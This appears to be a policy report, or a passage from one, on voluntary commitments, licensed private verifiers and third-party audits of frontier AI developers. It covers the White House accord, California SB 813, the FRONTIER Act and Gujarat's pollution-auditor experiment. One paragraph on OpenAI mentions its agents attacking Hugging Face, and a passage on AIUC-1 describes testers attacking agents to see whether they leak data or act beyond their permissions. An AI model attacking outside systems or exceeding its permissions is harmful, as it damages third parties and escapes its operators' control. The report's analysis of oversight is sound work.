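The White House did not explain how it would hold companies to the 2023 pledges. Michigan Public (2023) quotes Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, who promised to use "every lever" but conceded that "we do need legislation". In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies stated that they intended to keep the pledges until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Congress has passed no such law, so by that wording the pledges still apply to the companies that signed.

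In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed guide based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

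A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, because Wang and colleagues could count only what it had made public. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so the real figure for model weights may be higher. But customers and outside officials cannot see those measures either, and a promise that nobody can check does little to reassure them. The study also had no comparison group of non-signatories, so it cannot show whether the pledges changed companies' conduct. King and Lenox could test this for the chemical industry.

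Trump's accord omits the promise on which companies scored worst, and without public reports, anyone scoring them again would have less to assess. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew at the time that voluntary pledges would not be enough, and that Biden therefore followed them with an executive order.

### Critics and defenders

The Cato Institute, in one of the fuller defences of the accord, argues that a voluntary text can adapt as AI changes, and that audits may reveal a weak procedure before anyone is harmed. Companies avoid the delays of government licensing, while the public promise gives the FTC something to enforce. Mehta adds that companies want people in America and abroad to trust their products. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not all the companies would ever do.

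Cato also objects that the accord does not name an agency to decide whether controls are robust, or specify whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution. Cato worries that these gaps could let the government punish companies almost at will, and gives the export controls imposed on Anthropic's models as an example. It adds that smaller developers had no part in writing the text, and that a new laboratory that ignored it would face no clear consequence.

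Critics reply that the signatories gave up almost nothing. AI Central argues that they already had all four layers, and Eastland notes that several, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators. That criticism may be slightly overstated, because in December the six companies gave themselves until the end of the month to form an internal team and hire an auditor, which suggests that at least some still had work to do.

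A stronger objection, from Martin, is that the accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives. A company will move staff and computing power from improving its models to making them safer only if it would lose more by neglecting safety than by falling behind. An accord without penalties adds little to the cost of neglecting safety, and the FTC would add to it only if companies expected to be caught.

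OpenAI's record gives the critics some evidence. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI already had a board committee of the kind the accord describes when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the committee was either left out of the relevant discussions or failed to act. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored security concerns staff raised months earlier. A board committee can act only on what it knows, and an outside auditor could take such warnings to the directors without waiting for managers to pass them on, provided that the company lets the auditor speak to the staff who have them.

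## Licensed private verifiers

Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor, and the auditor needs no licence. An older proposal would have the government license the auditors and tell them what result to achieve, but let them decide how to test for it. In 2026 California and Connecticut passed mild versions of this idea, and two members of Congress introduced a much stronger one.

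### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, propose that the government decide what outcome it wants and license several private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits. Each regulator would develop its own rules and tools, such as risk assessments, and directly regulate the developers that buy its services. Developers would have to buy from one of these regulators but could choose which.

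Suppose a government requires that no model give real help to someone making a nerve agent. One private regulator might hire chemists to question each model before release, and another might write software that watches conversations for suspicious requests. Developers would prefer whichever cost less or delayed them less, so both regulators would have a reason to improve their methods. To stop regulators from winning customers by letting more dangerous models through, the government checks results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients don't meet the requirement.

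Hadfield and Clark developed the argument in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They expected private regulators to invent new ways of regulating, including some that use AI. A private regulator could also pay engineers what AI companies pay, which CAISI cannot. It could work in several countries and adapt its service to each government's demands, so governments would not have to agree on one rulebook.

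They accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances, and frontier models may be one of the harder cases. If a government licensed private regulators for lifts, it could count accidents and soon see which regulators' clients had too many. With frontier models, it cannot wait for engineered epidemics to reveal which regulators are failing, and several years without one would prove little about any regulator's tests. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods, although it licensed them largely because it lacked the expertise to do that.

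*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew heavily on Hadfield and Clark but made the arrangement voluntary. Developers that joined would gain some protection from lawsuits over what their customers did with a model. California's legislature considered a similar proposal.

### California's SB 813

State senator Jerry McNerney proposed licensing private verifiers in March 2025, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025). The state's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Applicants would have to submit a plan for reducing risk and show that they were independent of the industry, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Each organization would hold its designation for three years at a time. It would certify developers, audit how they handled risks, withdraw certificates from systems that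 no longer complied, and report every year to the legislature and the attorney general.

The legislature weakened the reward for certified companies as the bill moved along:

| Version | Who would approve the verifiers | What a company would gain in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Immunity from civil claims over harm from a certified model or application |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | A presumption that it took reasonable care, which the other side could rebut |
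| Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The court may consider an audit, but the audit does not settle the case |

The first row follows the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the second the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), and the third the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient's family sues the developer. Under the March version, the family would have lost unless it could show intentional misconduct, the one exception Pillsbury mentions. Under the May version, it could have won by proving the developer was careless. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove that anyway, so the presumption would have protected developers far less than immunity. Under the law as signed, the jury hears about the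 audit along with the other evidence. A judge might well have allowed that without the new law.

At least one likely beneficiary of the original bargain opposed it before the governor signed the final version. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that liability rules should not offer "blanket safe harbors from responsibility".

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, after votes of 37 to 0 in the Senate and 53 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. It takes effect in January 2027. By then lawmakers had renamed the private bodies "independent verification organizations" and dropped a plan for a new state commission to oversee them. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and the criteria for designation. An applicant must submit:

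- evidence of its qualifications, and of how it meets the agency's criteria;
- the benchmarks, technology, metrics and methods it proposes to use;
- any documents the agency needs to check these claims.

The agency must also create procedures for suspending a verifier, for example over conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or poor computer security. A verifier may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

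Designation is weaker than a licence, because no company has to hire a verifier and auditors can keep working without being designated. For now, the law's most practical effect may come from the working groups that the agency must convene to help identify standards. These groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency must report their findings to the legislature. By contrast, the White House accord left six competing companies to arrange such meetings themselves.

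### Other states

Connecticut is running a pilot of this model. Its Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five verifiers, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in private lawsuits, according to Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for the model. A university institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. The legislature passed the pilot twice in 2026, first in a broad AI bill that Governor Ned Lamont signed and then, with small changes, in a second bill.

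The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only ordered a study. It gave a state commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a framework for verifiers was feasible and, if the commission favoured one, whether the state could license them. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would create a licence, but in January 2026 it had only been introduced in the House.

Illinois, unlike California, requires yearly audits but does not require the auditor to have a licence. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must show competence, including technical expertise in frontier safety, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but frontier AI auditors have hardly any, so the first auditors will largely decide what the phrase means. Crowell & Moring adds that the auditor and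 the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a summary of the report within 30 days.

New York's legislature had passed a similar audit rule, but it was removed from the law after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

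The strongest version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It combines a compulsory assessment, as in Illinois, with verifiers licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. Smaller frontier developers above a lower threshold would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety framework, and the auditor would not need a licence.

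In its plan, an applicant would have to describe its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would get developers to fix faults, and who would do the work. The under secretary could license the applicant only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry.

Once hired, the verifier would work like this:

1. It sees the developer's unredacted records and can question its staff. The assessment covers models that the company uses only internally.
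2. At least every six months it sends a report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see it.
3. The developer has 14 days to say how it will correct any faults, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
4. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe could be imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend work on the model.

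The developer must also publish a redacted copy of each report.

The under secretary would have to revoke a licence if, for example, the verifier lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous. In the last case, a verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and the developer had ignored its advice, which would give verifiers a good reason to report faults in writing.

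The bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless somebody died or was seriously injured through the verifier's wilful misconduct. Losing its licence would therefore be nearly the only penalty a careless verifier faced. Without protection from lawsuits, few firms would risk approving a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage, but the protection would also remove the threat of being sued, which makes accountants careful.

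The measure of success is also a problem. Verifiers would check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results if one expected the model to cure more diseases. Hadfield and Clark wanted the government to choose the outcome, but this wording leaves much of that choice to the verifier unless the under secretary's regulations make the standard more precise.

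Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it would license organisations to judge each developer's framework and keep detailed technical standards out of the statute. OpenAI's June 2026 plan was close to the bill in calling for CAISI to certify outside assessors and for the most capable developers to undergo regular assessments by them. But OpenAI did not want CAISI to be able to block a release.

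At the start of December 2026 the bill was still in the House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. That month Trahan published an outline of a rewritten version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July text, drafted with the Illinois law and others in mind, would have barred states from imposing their own new duties on outside audits. The rewrite would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Trahan's party takes control of the House in January.

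### Certificates without a licence

Companies can already pay for AI certification that does not depend on any of these laws. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. To earn it, a company must make named people responsible for AI, assess the risks and the effects on the people affected, keep records, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. A certification firm reads the documents, interviews staff and normally returns every year until the certificate expires after three years. Business customers ask for it when they vet suppliers, as they do with the older certificate on information security. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one.

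Like EN 18286, the standard covers procedure, so an assessor does not test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon.

AIUC-1 resembles a product test for AI agents that businesses buy, such as customer-service bots. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, published the standard in 2025. Testers attack the agent to see whether it leaks data, invents answers or acts beyond its permissions, and they repeat the tests at least every three months. Most buyers are companies worried that an agent will cost them money or embarrass them.

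AIUC-1 also calls for safeguards against cyberattacks and against help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which goes beyond ISO/IEC 42001. But the test covers a finished product with its safeguards switched on. It does not measure what the underlying model could do without them, which CAISI's testers often examine. The company that trained the model may have no part in the AIUC-1 process.

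The link with insurance is useful because an insurer that pays for failures wants accurate tests. The nuclear industry's insurer used INPO's grades for the same reason. But an insurer learns from claims, and after a hundred claims for leaked customer records it would have learned very little about how likely a model is to help start an epidemic.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In nearly all these arrangements, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, as American defence contractors do. Illinois's rules on financial interests and California's rules on fees do not stop a company from switching to a more lenient auditor the following year.

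An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this matters. Factories there that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The auditors already needed the regulator's approval, which they could lose. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to study 473 factories over two years. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

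Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians returned soon afterwards to repeat a random 20 per cent of the measurements. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would please the client and still look plausible. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

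The researchers introduced the parts together, so the experiment cannot show which one produced the results. It is still some of the best evidence available on auditors, because factories were randomly assigned to the new system and the audits could be checked against independent measurements. King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry's safety code had neither advantage. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

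### What AI auditing could copy

Repeat checks would be the easiest part of Gujarat's approach to copy. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. To match Gujarat, the government would have to choose reports at random and give the repeat to a different verifier. The second verifier would need to test the same version of the model with the same safeguards and allow for chance, since two honest tests of 100 tasks can easily differ by several percentage points.

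The share of reports the government must re-check to deter lying depends on how many clients a verifier has. In an invented example, a verifier has four clients that each pay $3 million a year, and any of them would leave after a bad report. If the verifier reports a fault honestly, it loses one client and keeps $9 million a year. If it hides the fault, it keeps $12 million unless a re-check exposes it, in which case it loses its licence and all its income. When the government re-checks one report in five, hiding the fault is worth 80 per cent of $12 million on average, or $9.6 million, so the verifier earns slightly more by lying.

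The government would have to re-check more than one divided by the number of clients, as a share of a verifier's reports, to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty. That is more than one report in 40 for a firm that audits 40 factories, but more than one in four for a verifier with four clients and more than half for a verifier with two. Probably fewer than a dozen developers would be large enough for the FRONTIER Act's assessments, so most verifiers would have few clients.

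**Central payment** solves this more directly, but only if the client also loses the power to choose the verifier. Funding is not a serious obstacle, because the bill already provides for fees from large developers to cover the cost of registering them. The government could collect the verifiers' fees the same way and pass them on.

**Random assignment** is harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and where measuring smoke is a fairly standard skill. An AI verifier that is strong on hacking may know little biology. The FRONTIER Act would help by letting verifiers subcontract specialised work. The under secretary could also draw at random from a short list of qualified firms and keep each pairing for a few years, so that developers don't have to open their most sensitive systems to a new team every six months.

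**Paying verifiers for accuracy** requires a true answer to compare their findings with. Such an answer exists for some questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it described or whether its monitoring was switched on, but not for the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. Paying verifiers to agree with each other instead would only teach them to copy.

An AI auditor can examine only what the developer shows it, whereas the auditors in Gujarat could find the chimney by themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades audits by how much assurance they provide. The lowest of its four levels is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper argues that publishing more information cannot replace audits, because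 many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

Gujarat's remedies give an auditor a reason to report what it finds, but they do not help it find what a developer has hidden. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring verifiers to describe any limits on their access in each report. A verifier that depended on the developer for its next contract might understate those limits.
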